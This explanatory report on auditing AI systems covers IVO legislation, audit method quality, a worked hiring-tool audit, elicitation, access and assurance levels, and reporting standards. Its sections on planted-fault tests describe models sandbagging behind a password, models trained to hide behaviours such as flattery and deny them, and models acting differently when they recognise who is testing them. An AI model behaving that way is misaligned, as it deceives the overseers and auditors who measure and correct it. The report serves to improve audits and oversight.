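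The "minimum internal standards" cover the companies' own safety controls. They are not auditing standards, because they don't specify what evidence an auditor should collect, how to test it or what to publish. At most, they could serve as audit criteria. For example, an auditor might check whether a company had followed its own rule about who can switch off its monitoring software.

If so, each company would choose both its auditor and the rules the auditor applied. A pass would show that the company had kept its own promises, and outsiders would need to read those promises to judge what a pass meant. The timetable is also a problem, because the companies were to hire auditors a month before the internal standards were due, and Stan notes that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract and still have no finished audit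 a year later.

The commitments may still be useful. Six of the industry's most important companies have publicly accepted that they should have outside auditors, which will make it awkward for them to argue later that outside audits are impractical. The auditors will also learn what access they need and where companies resist, and lawmakers could draw on that experience.

### State and federal rules on who may audit

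Several states have gone further and started to define who may do this work. Their laws often use the term "independent verification organisation" (IVO), which Kalkar and colleagues define as a licensed, independent and expert-led body that assesses whether an AI system meets specific criteria. They list these measures:

| Measure | Status | Who may audit | Who must have an audit |
|---|---|---|---|
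| California SB 813 | Passed September 2026 | IVOs that show a state agency their expertise, independence and documented methods | Nobody |
| California AB 1405 | Companion to SB 813 | AI auditors, who must register with the state by 2029 | Nobody, as far as the registration duty goes |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Passed May 2026 | Up to five IVOs that the state selects for a pilot | The pilot assesses systems against risk standards set by the state |
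| Illinois SB 315 | In law since July 2026 | Qualified, independent professionals | Large developers of advanced AI, every year from 2028, for catastrophic risks |
| Virginia HB 797 | Enacted April 2026 | Not yet decided; a state commission may study whether IVOs would work | Nobody |
| Ohio HB 628 | Introduced December 2025 | Holders of a voluntary IVO licence who show independence and rigorous methods | Nobody |
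| Federal "Great American Artificial Intelligence Act" | Discussion draft, June 2026 | IVOs licensed mainly by CAISI | The draft concerns advanced models and catastrophic risk |
| Federal FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced July 2026 | IVOs licensed through the Department of Commerce | Large developers of advanced AI, every six months |

California has set rules for how an organisation becomes an IVO but doesn't require any company to hire one. Illinois does require audits, but it leaves more to the judgement of the "qualified" people who perform them. A state that combined the two approaches would have both a supply of vetted auditors and a reason for companies to use them.

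Registration also differs from designation. With a register, the state can see who is selling audits and investigate complaints more easily, but being listed doesn't by itself show that an auditor is competent. California's test for designating IVOs requires evidence of expertise and methods, so it comes closer to accreditation. Its value will depend on how strictly the agency judges that evidence.

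The two federal measures were still proposals when Kalkar and colleagues described them in November 2026. Both would make the Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, mainly responsible for licensing.

Most of this legislation would do little about the CV screener. Kalkar and colleagues criticise lawmakers for concentrating on the biggest developers and on catastrophic risks, when the need for an outside check depends on how a model is used. The same model can draft emails and screen job applicants, and in their view only the screening may need independent verification. They work for organisations active in AI evaluation, which could gain business if more systems needed evaluating, but the gap they describe is real. Under the Illinois law, an auditor would examine whether a company's most advanced model could contribute to a catastrophe, but an employer who used the same model to reject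 nurses' job applications would have no obligations to the state.

Lawmakers acknowledge in many of the bills that there are no settled standards for assessing AI or the organisations that verify it. According to Kalkar and colleagues, they fill the gap by relying on existing federal, state and international guidance. A voluntary text can therefore acquire legal weight without a vote to make it binding. An organisation applying for designation in California must document its methods, and the easiest way to defend them may be to cite the international network's guidance or NIST AI 800-2. If the agency accepted that, other applicants would probably do the same, and a practice that a few officials and company representatives discussed in San Diego would in effect become a condition of entering the profession.

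## What makes an audit method robust

An auditor can document a method carefully, cite international guidance in its support and still miss an obvious fault. A method's robustness depends on several properties, and a method can have some of them without the others. The table gives examples from the CV screener.

| Property | Meaning | A method that has it | A method that lacks it |
|---|---|---|---|
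| Checkable criteria | Evidence can settle whether the tool meets the condition | Compare selection rates with a stated minimum | Ask whether the vendor "takes fairness seriously" |
| Construct validity | The test measures what the auditor says it measures | Use CVs that differ only in the name to measure the effect of a name | Count staff training courses to measure bias in the scores |
| External validity | The result holds in real use | Test the deployed tool with the employer's prompt and cut-off | Test the bare model with the auditor's own prompt |
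| Repeatability | Another auditor gets the same result | Rerun saved code on saved records | Rely on one expert's unrecorded impressions of 30 CVs |
| Sufficient access | The auditor can get the evidence the question needs | Draw a random sample from the full application log | Use 50 applications that the vendor picked |
| Independence | The auditor loses nothing by reporting bad news | A regulator assigns and pays the auditor | The vendor reads the draft, then decides whether to renew the contract |
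| Resistance to gaming | The vendor can't pass without meeting the criterion | Submit secret test CVs through the normal application form | Use published test CVs that the vendor can train on |

Some of these properties conflict. Secret test CVs are hard to game, but the secrecy prevents outsiders from repeating the test. One compromise is to show the test to a second auditor in confidence and publish it after its last use.

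### Repeatable but wrong

TikTok audits show that a method can be repeatable and still mislead. For *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, researchers spent about nine person-months rebuilding earlier studies of what drives the app's recommendations. When they repeated some tests within a short period, they found no significant differences, but their results differed from those of more than three years earlier. An earlier study had found that following an account influenced later recommendations most, while the new audit found that watching a video did. Choosing another metric could also completely change the findings of the same audit.

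They then requested TikTok's data on their simulated users. The data suggested that the recommender may have ignored some of the bots' likes and follows, and the website's follow function didn't seem to work even for ordinary accounts. If so, part of the audit lacked construct validity, because follows that don't register can't show the effect of following, and repeating the test wouldn't change that.

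Results can also depend on the judge, including when the judge is a language model. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), three models checked the same 300 solutions to science problems for misleading shortcuts. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 each flagged about 26% and agreed with each other on 92.5% of the solutions. GPT-5.2 flagged 46%. The study's qualitative conclusions held even under the most lenient judge, so a comparison between two systems may hold when the judge changes. But if a criterion allowed shortcuts in at most 30% of solutions, this set would pass with Gemini or Claude as the judge and fail with GPT-5.2.

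The same study also tested whether judges were more lenient toward their own solutions. GPT-5.2 flagged 35.3% of its own solutions and 41.9% of other models', which is mild self-leniency. However, the other two judges flagged only 21.6% of GPT-5.2's solutions, fewer than GPT-5.2 did. Using an independent auditor removes one source of error, but that auditor can still be too lenient.

### The criterion audit

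In the criterion audit that Lam and colleagues propose, the auditor breaks the requirements of a law or standard into checkable criteria. The system must satisfy all of them, so failing one means failing the audit. Lam and colleagues want the criteria to be public, the auditors to have standardised training and accreditation, and at least some of the results to be published. The audit then has five steps:

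1. The auditor learns how the system works and decides what is in scope.
2. The company submits evidence for each criterion. The auditor reviews it, asks for more if necessary and forms a preliminary opinion.
3. The auditor checks that the evidence is true, for example by watching staff rerun a calculation, and reaches a final opinion.
4. The auditor publishes a verdict on each criterion and on the whole audit. The company may first check the draft for factual errors and omissions.
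5. The system receives a certificate recording the outcome.

Lam and colleagues prefer audits in which the company runs the tests and the auditor checks them, because this is efficient and because auditors who run their own tests may find it hard to judge them impartially. But the company can then decide what to leave out, and Lam and colleagues accept that testing by the auditor may protect better against rubber-stamping. They allow auditors to combine the two approaches, which seems the safest option when the raw records are available.

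New York's hiring law requires little more than impact ratios, but Lam and colleagues derived 14 criteria from it. Eight concern the ratios and the data behind them. Three require that someone at the company be accountable for the risk of bias, have clear duties, and have carried them out. The other three require an assessment of the risks. Findings in one part can affect another. For example, if the risk assessment finds that recruiters mostly contact candidates on the first page of results, the auditor should ask whether the impact ratio takes account of who appears on that page.

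Each criterion has more detailed conditions. For example, a company may leave out a group that makes up less than 2% of the sample, but it must justify this and disclose the group's size and selection rate. The ethnic group that two auditors disagreed about earlier, with four applicants out of 204, would fall just below that limit, so a company could leave it out but would have to tell readers.

Much still depends on the auditor's judgement. The company has to justify its choice of "positive outcome", which might be an interview or a job offer, and the auditor decides whether the justification is good enough. If a ratio is below 0.8, the company must explain why the group is at a disadvantage. The risk assessment must be "sufficiently rigorous", and two competent auditors could easily disagree about whether it is. Lam and colleagues acknowledge that auditors mostly learn to make these decisions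 on the job.

They also worry about opinion shopping, in which companies look for the auditor most likely to pass them. They all work for BABL AI, which sells this kind of audit, so they have an interest in the method's success but also know first-hand the pressure to make audits easy.

### A worked audit of the CV screener

Suppose an employer states that its CV screener "is fair to applicants". "Fair" could mean equal selection rates, equal accuracy or identical treatment of identical CVs. Choosing among these is partly an ethical question. Assume that a regulator has chosen selection rates and set a minimum ratio of four-fifths between women and men. The auditor still has to define the other words:

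| Word in the claim | What the auditor makes of it |
|---|---|
| "Tool" | Every version the employer used in 2025, with the cut-off in force on the day |
| "Applicants" | Everyone whose CV the tool received, whether or not it gave a score |
| "Fair" | The share of women's CVs that reached a recruiter was at least four-fifths of the share of men's |

The criterion becomes: "Of all the CVs it received in 2025, the tool forwarded women's to recruiters at a rate at least four-fifths of the rate for men's."

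The employer submits a spreadsheet, the tool's log, a history of changes to the cut-off and the forms on which applicants stated their sex. According to the spreadsheet, the tool forwarded 600 of 2,000 men (30%) and 375 of 1,500 women (25%). The women's rate is 0.83 times the men's, so the auditor's preliminary opinion is that the tool meets the criterion.

The auditor then watches an analyst repeat the calculation from the log, which contains 240 more people than the spreadsheet. The tool had rejected 40 men and 200 women without scoring them because their CVs showed a career break of more than two years. The analyst who made the spreadsheet had deleted every row without a score, perhaps thinking these were errors. The criterion covers every CV received, so the auditor puts them back:

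- Men: 600/2,040 = 29.4%
- Women: 375/1,700 = 22.1%
- Ratio: 22.1/29.4 = 0.75

The tool fails. Lam and colleagues' criteria also require a significance test, which here gives a z-score of about 5.1. If men and women had the same chance of selection, a gap this large would appear in fewer than one in a million samples.

The same records would have produced a pass if the criterion had said "all CVs the tool scored". Much of the judgement in this audit was therefore in choosing one phrase of the criterion, before anyone looked at the data. Other judgements came later, such as how to count people who applied twice or didn't state their sex.

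The auditor could find the missing applicants only because the tool had kept unscored CVs in the log. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, define auditability as a system's capacity for independent assessment, which depends on things like traceable data, documentation and access to logs. They distinguish it from explainability, and the auditor in this example found the fault without knowing how the model turns a CV into a score.

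### Measuring what a model can do

Past records don't help when a tool is new or its owner wants to use it differently, so the auditor has to test it. The July 2026 guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science gives a procedure for automated tests. A hospital might, for example, want to know whether the CV screener can handle applications from nurses.

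1. **Objective.** The evaluator states what the test is for. Here, the hospital wants to decide whether to let the tool screen nurses.
2. **Construct.** The evaluator defines the ability in question, such as recognising whether a CV shows a current nursing registration and two years of ward experience. Reading dates and recognising foreign qualifications are different skills, so the evaluator measures them separately.
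3. **Choice of tests.** The evaluator looks for existing tests, reads some of the questions, and checks that they aren't too easy or too hard. There should be enough questions to detect a real difference, and the model shouldn't have seen the answers in training.
4. **Protocol.** The evaluator fixes the prompts, settings and scoring. Every model's answers need the same scoring rules. The prompts may differ if the aim is to find each model's best performance, because a prompt that suits one model can hide another's ability.
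5. **Elicitation.** The evaluator looks for the prompts and settings that bring out the ability.
6. **Quality checks.** The evaluator starts with small trial runs, reads transcripts, and compares automated grades with human ones on a sample. These checks can reveal that a model found the answers online or misread the instructions, or that the provider was running a degraded version of it.

The network warns that automation can push evaluators towards testing abilities that a machine can score easily. Software can check whether the screener found a registration number, but it's much harder to automate judging whether six years in a care home prepared someone for a hospital ward. A test made up mostly of registration number checks could give the tool an excellent score for the less important half of the job.

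Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes a Transluce experiment that kept the tasks the same but varied who the model thought was asking. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer AI company employees more cautiously. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer did, so reading their transcripts would not expose the problem.

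### How weak elicitation makes a model look safe

An evaluator who tries one plain prompt and records a failure has learned little about what the model can do. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), a claim about a model's abilities that doesn't describe the elicitation is a claim about one test configuration. The paper cites work by METR in which changing the elicitation affected results on certain agentic tasks much more than changing the model version did. An auditor who tested an old model well and a new one badly could easily conclude that the new one was less dangerous.

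Suppose a company promises extra safeguards if a model can break into a certain type of computer system at least half the time. The model succeeds in 15% of attempts. An evaluator who allows one attempt per system reports 15%, well below the limit. A real attacker could try ten times and keep whatever worked. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is:

1 − 0.85^10 ≈ 0.80

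If better tools raised the success rate to 30% per attempt, at least one of ten independent attempts would succeed about 97% of the time. The model looks safe in the evaluation because the evaluator didn't try as hard as an attacker would.

Elicitation can also make a model look better than it is. If an evaluator tries 50 prompts and reports the best score on the same questions, that score partly reflects luck. The network therefore recommends splitting the questions into three sets. With 200 questions, an evaluator might use 4 to explore the model's behaviour, 150 to improve the prompts and the last 46 only for the final score. These proportions are a rule of thumb, but the network describes tuning prompts and reporting scores on the same data as one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

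### Tests on systems with known faults

Some researchers have tested audit methods by planting faults for auditors to find. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes one such test for sandbagging, in which a model hides what it can do. One team prepared five models. Two underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a password, and three were honest but had odd habits that might look suspicious. A second team had 160 person-hours to work out which models were sandbagging.

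The second team classified one of the five models correctly. It missed one of the two sandbaggers and accused all three honest models of sandbagging. After another 80 person-hours, in which it could also train the models, it classified two correctly. Labelling all five models honest without testing them would have been correct for three.

However, the researchers restored a sandbagging model's full performance by training it on a single correct answer to the kind of question in the test. This worked on all the sandbaggers, but it sometimes improved honest models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been hiding anything. That is a serious limitation for an auditor who has to decide whether a company concealed something, though it may not matter much to one who wants to know how dangerous a model could be.

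Taylor and colleagues tested only ten models, including five from a practice round, and used one team of auditors, so they don't give a general detection rate. They also built the sandbagging models to fool auditors, and models that learn to sandbag by accident may be easier to catch. But a password-locked model's hidden ability may be easier to bring out than that of a model that sandbags for its own reasons.

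Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, ran a much larger test. They trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and to deny it when asked. An auditing agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It ended each run with ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right.

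With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58%. It used a helper model to write many varied passages, which the target model continued outside the usual chat format. A tool meant to make models more honest by altering their internal activity reduced success to 22.3%, partly because the agent wasted time on faults that models reported but didn't have.

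Some tools helped little because the agent didn't use them. It never tried a simpler version of the text-continuation tool in two-thirds of the runs where that version was available. A list of an auditor's tools is therefore weak evidence of how well the auditor can find faults.

The results also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Models that had learned it from documents were easier to audit than models that had learned it from example conversations. On the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. An auditor who tested a new tool only on the easy models would greatly overestimate how well it works.

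AuditBench doesn't measure false alarms, because every model had a planted behaviour and the agent faced no penalty for nine wrong guesses. Taylor and colleagues included honest models, and their auditors accused all of them. A better trial would combine the two designs, with dozens of faulty and clean systems and a penalty for false accusations. Both studies relied mainly on one family of model and tested only the search for hidden faults. Neither included company records, interviews or a hiring tool, so they can't show how often a full audit of the CV screener would succeed.

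### Whether more access means more rigour

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, argue that deeper access would help evaluators miss fewer dangerous abilities and raise fewer false alarms. They distinguish three levels of access. With black-box access, an evaluator can send prompts and read the outputs. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internal data, such as the probabilities it gives to possible words. White-box access covers all of the model's internals and lets the evaluator retrain it. Evaluators also need information about the model and enough time. Apollo Research and UK AISI, for example, had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5.

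The tests with planted faults support this argument only in part. More access helps if the auditor has a method that makes good use of it. In AuditBench, white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40% to 47% on the easiest models, but lowered it on models trained more strongly against confessing. The best black-box tools did better overall, though they also needed more than an ordinary chat window. However, the technique that let Taylor and colleagues recover hidden ability required permission to train the model.

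The type of data can matter more than the amount. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) simulated audits of two models, one predicting reoffending and the other healthcare coverage. The auditor received either summary statistics or individual records. Stripping down or anonymising the individual records could greatly increase errors, even in a simple comparison between groups. Adding random noise to summary counts usually does less damage, because no single person affects the totals much. In the worked audit, changing the number of forwarded women by five, up or down, would keep the ratio between 0.74 and 0.76.

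An auditor who had only the employer's totals could not have found the 240 missing applicants. Summary counts can be enough to calculate a ratio without showing whether the employer counted the right people.

Access also creates security risks. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators could leak trade secrets, carry knowledge from one company to a competitor, or misuse a version of the model that lacks safeguards. Even word probabilities can help someone work out a model's size. The researchers think companies can probably control these risks with temporary accounts, confidentiality agreements, supervised reading rooms, and software that lets evaluators study a model without copying it.

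Other industries already use most of these protections for documents. The technology for studying a model's internals securely is less proven. Brundage and colleagues describe a trial of one such system with Anthropic and UK AISI, but it covered only small models that weren't in commercial use. Security therefore justifies controlling how evaluators access the internals of the most powerful models, but it is a poor reason to refuse them documents or interviews. It is an even weaker reason for the vendor of a CV screener to refuse access, because the screener's log contains private information about applicants but nothing that could be used to launch a cyberattack.

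Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that giving an auditor a million documents has the same effect as giving them none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. In the worked audit, a short conversation with the analyst would probably have explained the missing rows faster than the log did. But auditors who spend months among a company's staff may start to see them as friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law, called embedding auditors in AI companies "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Rotating the auditors would reduce this risk, though each new team would have to learn the company's systems from scratch.

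### Levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that indicate how much confidence readers should place in an audit of an advanced AI company. At higher levels, auditors have more access, examine more of the company and rely less on its own statements.

| Level | Typical length | Access and scope | What it can detect | What it can miss | Feasible, as estimated in January 2026 |
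|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box access to one system, with some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; any deliberate concealment | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access to key systems, internal safety documents, and interviews across the company | Negligence; cherry-picked results; gaps between policy and practice | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
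| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, and authority to examine anything in the company | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, surprise inspections and several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Possibly late 2027 |

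The later dates depended on investment starting soon. Brundage and colleagues very roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year.

They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI, which they define as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. AAL-2 is their near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They admit that AAL-1 wouldn't count as an audit under some other fields' standards, because the auditor largely trusts the company's statements. It can still catch honest mistakes that standard tests reveal, so it's a reasonable starting point as long as nobody presents it as protection against a dishonest company.

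The levels describe how thoroughly auditors investigated, but nobody has yet measured how often audits at each level reach the right answer. Audits at higher levels should be more accurate, but AuditBench shows that extra tools can make an investigator perform worse. Several of the proposal's co-authors also work for organisations that evaluate AI models and could gain business from it, which is another reason to test the levels. A company could do this by planting the same faults in the systems it gives to an AAL-1 team and an AAL-2 team, then comparing what they find.

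Few vendors of hiring software could pay $1 million for an audit, but the main difference between the two lowest levels also applies to them. An auditor who took the employer's word would have accepted the spreadsheet and reported a ratio of 0.83. The log showed that the true ratio was 0.75, and checking it might have taken an extra afternoon.

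## What an audit has to document

The auditor of the CV screener found the 240 missing applicants because the tool had kept a log. Anyone checking the auditor's work also needs records, so an audit should produce a plan written beforehand, a log kept during the work, and a report at the end.

The plan lets an outsider check whether the auditor chose the test before seeing the results. The verdict on the CV screener depended on whether the criterion covered every CV or only the scored ones. Someone who has only the report can't tell whether the auditor settled that in advance or calculated both ratios and picked one.

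A second auditor can use the log to repeat the calculation and see what else the first auditor tried. The report is for readers who will never open the log, such as a rejected applicant or a busy regulator, and it needs enough detail for them to judge whether the verdict follows from the evidence. Few of the auditors in the 2022 survey gave outsiders any of this.

### The internal audit framework of 2020

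Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, made an early attempt to list the documents an audit should produce. Most of them worked at Google, and they designed the framework for first-party audits of products that haven't launched yet. It has five stages:

| Stage | What happens | Main documents |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Auditors establish what the product is for and whom it could harm | Ethical review of the intended use; social impact assessment |
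| Mapping | Auditors find out who built what, and interview them | Map of the people involved; map of the system; interview findings |
| Artifact collection | Auditors gather the developers' paperwork and look for gaps | Checklist of expected documents; model cards; datasheets |
| Testing | Auditors try to make the system fail | Test results; chart of risks by likelihood and severity |
| Reflection | Auditors compare the results with the company's principles | Final risk analysis; plan for fixing problems; design history file; summary report |

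A model card describes how developers built a model, what it is for and how well it works for different groups of people. A datasheet gives the same kind of information about a dataset, including how the data was collected. If these documents don't exist, the auditors can write them or require the product team to do so.

Raji and colleagues illustrate the stages with two invented products. The first is a photo booth that takes a picture when it detects a smile. The datasheet for its training photos shows that about 78% of the people in them are 45 or younger, and in tests, the detector works less well for some under-represented groups. The company could retrain the model on more varied photos and leave the smile trigger off unless a customer turns it on. The second product screens reports of child abuse, where a false alarm could separate a family and a missed case could lead to a child's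 death. The audit might lead the company to cancel that project.

American law requires makers of medical devices to document each stage of development, and they keep the evidence in a design history file. Raji and colleagues wanted an equivalent for algorithms, so that someone could later reconstruct the important decisions. For the CV screener, the file might show who decided to reject people with long career breaks, and whether anyone objected.

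The framework's weakness is that internal auditors share the company's interests and measure the product against the company's own principles. Raji and colleagues acknowledge the first problem and describe internal audits as one part of a larger system of checks. They don't specify how close to equal a model's results must be across groups for the model to be acceptable. The early documents record a product's purpose and risks, but the five stages don't require auditors to file a test plan with anyone before they see the results.

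### Writing the plan first

Preregistration fills that gap. Researchers write down their questions, methods and analysis before they collect data, and put the document in a repository that records the date. It is common in medicine and psychology, where researchers had too often reported the results that suited them. Carro, Burnell and colleagues, in *PREP-Eval*, adapt it to AI evaluation in six phases:

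1. Set the goals of the evaluation.
2. Choose the tests and decide how to analyse the results.
3. Write a project plan, then preregister everything decided so far.
4. Collect the data, starting with small pilots.
5. Analyse the data as planned, and look into anything unexpected.
6. Draw conclusions and publish or file a final report that explains every departure from the plan.

Evaluators can change their minds under this protocol. If half the test CVs turn out to contain typing errors, the evaluators should fix them. But they have to disclose any change, and readers can then decide whether the reason for it is convincing.

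A date stamp proves when someone filed a plan, but not that they filed it before running the test. Registering a finished study is harder to hide in medicine, where recruiting patients takes months, than in AI, where an evaluator might test a model in an afternoon and register the plan that evening. Carro and colleagues think public registration discourages this, because reviewers may ask for changes to the plan, and an evaluator who had already finished would have to run the test again. As another safeguard, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which calls preregistration best practice, would have its evaluators get the experiments and a draft of the report approved before they start setting up the model for testing. An auditor of the CV screener could similarly register the criterion before the employer hands over any records.

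The registration can be private, open only to a review board or another trusted party. This protects secret tests, but everyone else has to take that party's word that the auditor followed the plan.

Carro and colleagues cite evidence from other sciences that preregistration tends to reduce false positives. The evidence for AI is thin so far. Of their six worked examples, five apply the protocol to evaluations others had already done, and one is hypothetical. The examples show that people can fill in the forms for quite different projects, but not that doing so would have made the results more accurate.

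### Keeping the log

An average score leaves out most of what happened in a test. The network therefore advises evaluators to keep everything received and produced by both the model being tested and any second model that graded its answers. They should also record the exact versions of the model and the test code, the company that ran the model, and every setting. If the CV screener's vendor updates the model in June, an auditor who wrote down only the product's name in May may never be able to repeat the test.

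Evaluators should label each run as debugging, prompt adjustment or final result. They should also record the settings they tried and rejected, and why. Suppose an evaluator runs the paired-CV test with 12 prompts and reports only the one with the smallest gap between ethnic groups. The report might be accurate in every detail, but readers would learn about the other 11 prompts only from the log.

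Auditors can also use a log to answer questions that nobody had asked when it was recorded. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) gives an example from a test of AI customer-service agents. The researchers read full transcripts and found that the agents most often broke their rules by charging or refunding the wrong amount, which the final accuracy scores did not show.

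The auditor keeps the log and could leave things out. Software that records every run automatically makes omissions harder, which is a good reason to prefer it to notes written up later.

### Writing the report

*Audit Cards* (2025) found that most existing regulations and frameworks lack guidance on rigorous audit reporting. It proposed a structured format in which auditors state their main claims and justify each one.

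Evaluators now have more guidance, including a section on analysing and reporting results in NIST AI 800-2, the American draft that the network built on. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the practices are preliminary and voluntary, and NIST asked the public which were established and which were only emerging. Princeton University researchers say the draft recommends that evaluators quantify uncertainty, consider publishing results for each question as well as the total, and qualify their claims. It lists releasing transcripts as an emerging practice.

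The Princeton researchers wanted stronger qualifications, and argue that nobody should present a single run as proof of reliable ability. They had run 14 leading models through more than 500 benchmark runs and found that the same agent often got different results on the same task under the same conditions. Two agents that each succeed 70% of the time may be very different to work with if one always fails at the same tasks and the other fails unpredictably.

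In 2026, Canada's AI Safety Institute published a shorter list, *What information should AI evaluators share?*, through the government department Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED). The table applies its six items to an invented paired-CV test for the hospital that wants to screen nurses.

| Item | Too vague | Specific enough |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | "To test for bias" | To help the hospital decide whether to let the tool rank nurses' applications |
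| Method | "We used paired CVs" | 400 pairs in English, identical except for the name; a pair counts as different if only one CV passes the cut-off |
| System settings | "The vendor's latest model" | Version 4.2, with the hospital's own prompt, a cut-off of 70 and the randomness setting at zero |
| Uncertainty | "A gap of 3 percentage points" | A gap of 3 points, with a 95% interval from 1 to 5 |
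| Limits | "Results may not generalise" | No CVs with foreign qualifications, and no evidence about what recruiters do with the scores |
| Conflicts of interest | "The auditor is independent" | The vendor paid for the test, and one evaluator worked there until 2024 |

If another model graded the answers, ISED wants the report to include that model's version and prompt, and how much people checked its grades. Evaluators should also mention questions whose answers change over time. "Who is the Prime Minister of Canada?" is a reasonable test of general knowledge, but a reader needs to know when the evaluator wrote down the correct answer.

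This list is about evaluations, so an audit report should also state each criterion, the verdict on it, and who has to act on a failure.

### How much published results leave out

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, built a system that collects published test results and shows readers what is missing. They drew its contents from 52 papers on evaluation practice and refined it through interviews with 12 people, including engineers, evaluators and policy staff. (Their abstract gives the number of interviews as ten.)

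The system, released in June 2026, covers four questions: whether someone could rerun the test, how complete the documentation is, who reported the score and what risks the test carries, and whether readers can fairly compare the score with others. Researchers see the names of missing settings, while policymakers see a plain sentence, such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented."

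When Reuel and colleagues applied it to about 102,000 results from 5,816 models, the gaps were enormous:

- 96.5% of the combinations of model, test and metric lacked at least one basic setting that someone would need to rerun the test.
- Half of the 635 benchmarks had less than about 11% of the documentation that the system looks for.
- The space for a link to a preregistration was empty for every benchmark.
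- Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the pairings of a model with a test.

On 180 pairings that both developers and outside evaluators had reported, the developers filled in none of the basic settings and the evaluators about 17%.

Some of the missing information probably exists. The system takes much of its data from leaderboards and other public collections, so an evaluator may have kept a good log without publishing it, or recorded the settings in a document that the software didn't read. A blank therefore shows that readers of these sources can't easily check a result, but not that the evaluator was careless. A full entry doesn't prove quality, because the system mainly checks whether information is present. The system also covers only what evaluators publish, so documenting pilot runs and changes of plan is left to preregistration.

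When several organisations reported the same metric for the same model, their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 cases. The system doesn't allow for chance, though, and a difference of that size may mean very little when the test is small.

### What a score of 83 shows

Suppose a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. A reader usually wants to know how it would do on other questions of the same kind, and these 100 might happen to be easier or harder than most. ISED uses this example to argue that almost every evaluation should report a confidence interval. It gives a 95% interval of 74% to 89%, which matches a standard calculation called the Wilson method:

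(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the score (0.83), n is the number of questions (100), and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The result is 74.45% to 89.11%. If evaluators used this method on many tests, the interval would contain the model's true success rate about 95% of the time. The simpler textbook formula gives 76% to 90%, so a report should name the method it used.

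Suppose a rival model scores 87, with an interval of 79% to 92%. That interval overlaps heavily with the first model's, and ISED points out that there may be no statistical reason to think the rival is better.

Overlap is only a rough guide, though, and it can hide a real difference. The right approach is to test the difference itself. If both models answered the same 100 questions, the test should use only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. If the models were equally good, each of those questions would be equally likely to favor either one.

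| Rival's score | Only the rival was right | Only the first model was right | Chance of a split at least this uneven if the models are equally good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 87 | 4 | 0 | 12.5% |
| 87 | 14 | 10 | 54% |
| 90 | 7 | 0 | 1.6% |
| 90 | 17 | 10 | 25% |

By the usual 5% standard, a score of 87 isn't enough to show that the rival is better, whichever questions each model got right. A score of 90 might be, even though its interval, 83% to 94%, overlaps the first model's. If the rival correctly answered every question the first model did and seven more, chance is an unlikely explanation. If it correctly answered 17 questions that the first model missed, but missed ten that the first model got right, chance could easily explain the gap.

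A reader who has only the two totals can't tell these last two cases apart. This is a strong practical reason to publish the result for every question, as the NIST draft suggests. Evaluators can often do this without publishing the questions themselves.

The interval reflects only the uncertainty from which questions happened to be in the test. It doesn't account for a wrong answer key, a badly chosen prompt or a test that measures something other than what was intended. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* warns that common ways of analysing benchmarks may rest on unstated assumptions, confuse different notions of performance, or get the uncertainty wrong.

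### What auditors may keep back

ISED defaults to openness, except for dangerous content and test questions that could end up in training data. Companies often cite a third reason for withholding information, commercial secrecy. Withholding information for any of these reasons makes the work harder for outsiders to check, but the reasons aren't equally good.

The case for secrecy is strongest for dangerous content. A test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon may include correct instructions for making one, and a full account of how testers got past a model's safeguards would show others how to do the same. But when this material is withheld, outsiders can't check whether the questions are realistic or whether harmless answers were counted as dangerous. Evaluators can partly make up for this by explaining how they wrote and checked the questions and by publishing harmless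 examples in the same style. *STREAM* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests that drew on advice from 23 experts, aims to help outsiders judge whether a developer's report has enough detail to assess how rigorous the tests were. The danger doesn't justify hiding the number of questions, the scoring rule or who paid for the test, because none of these would help someone make a weapon.

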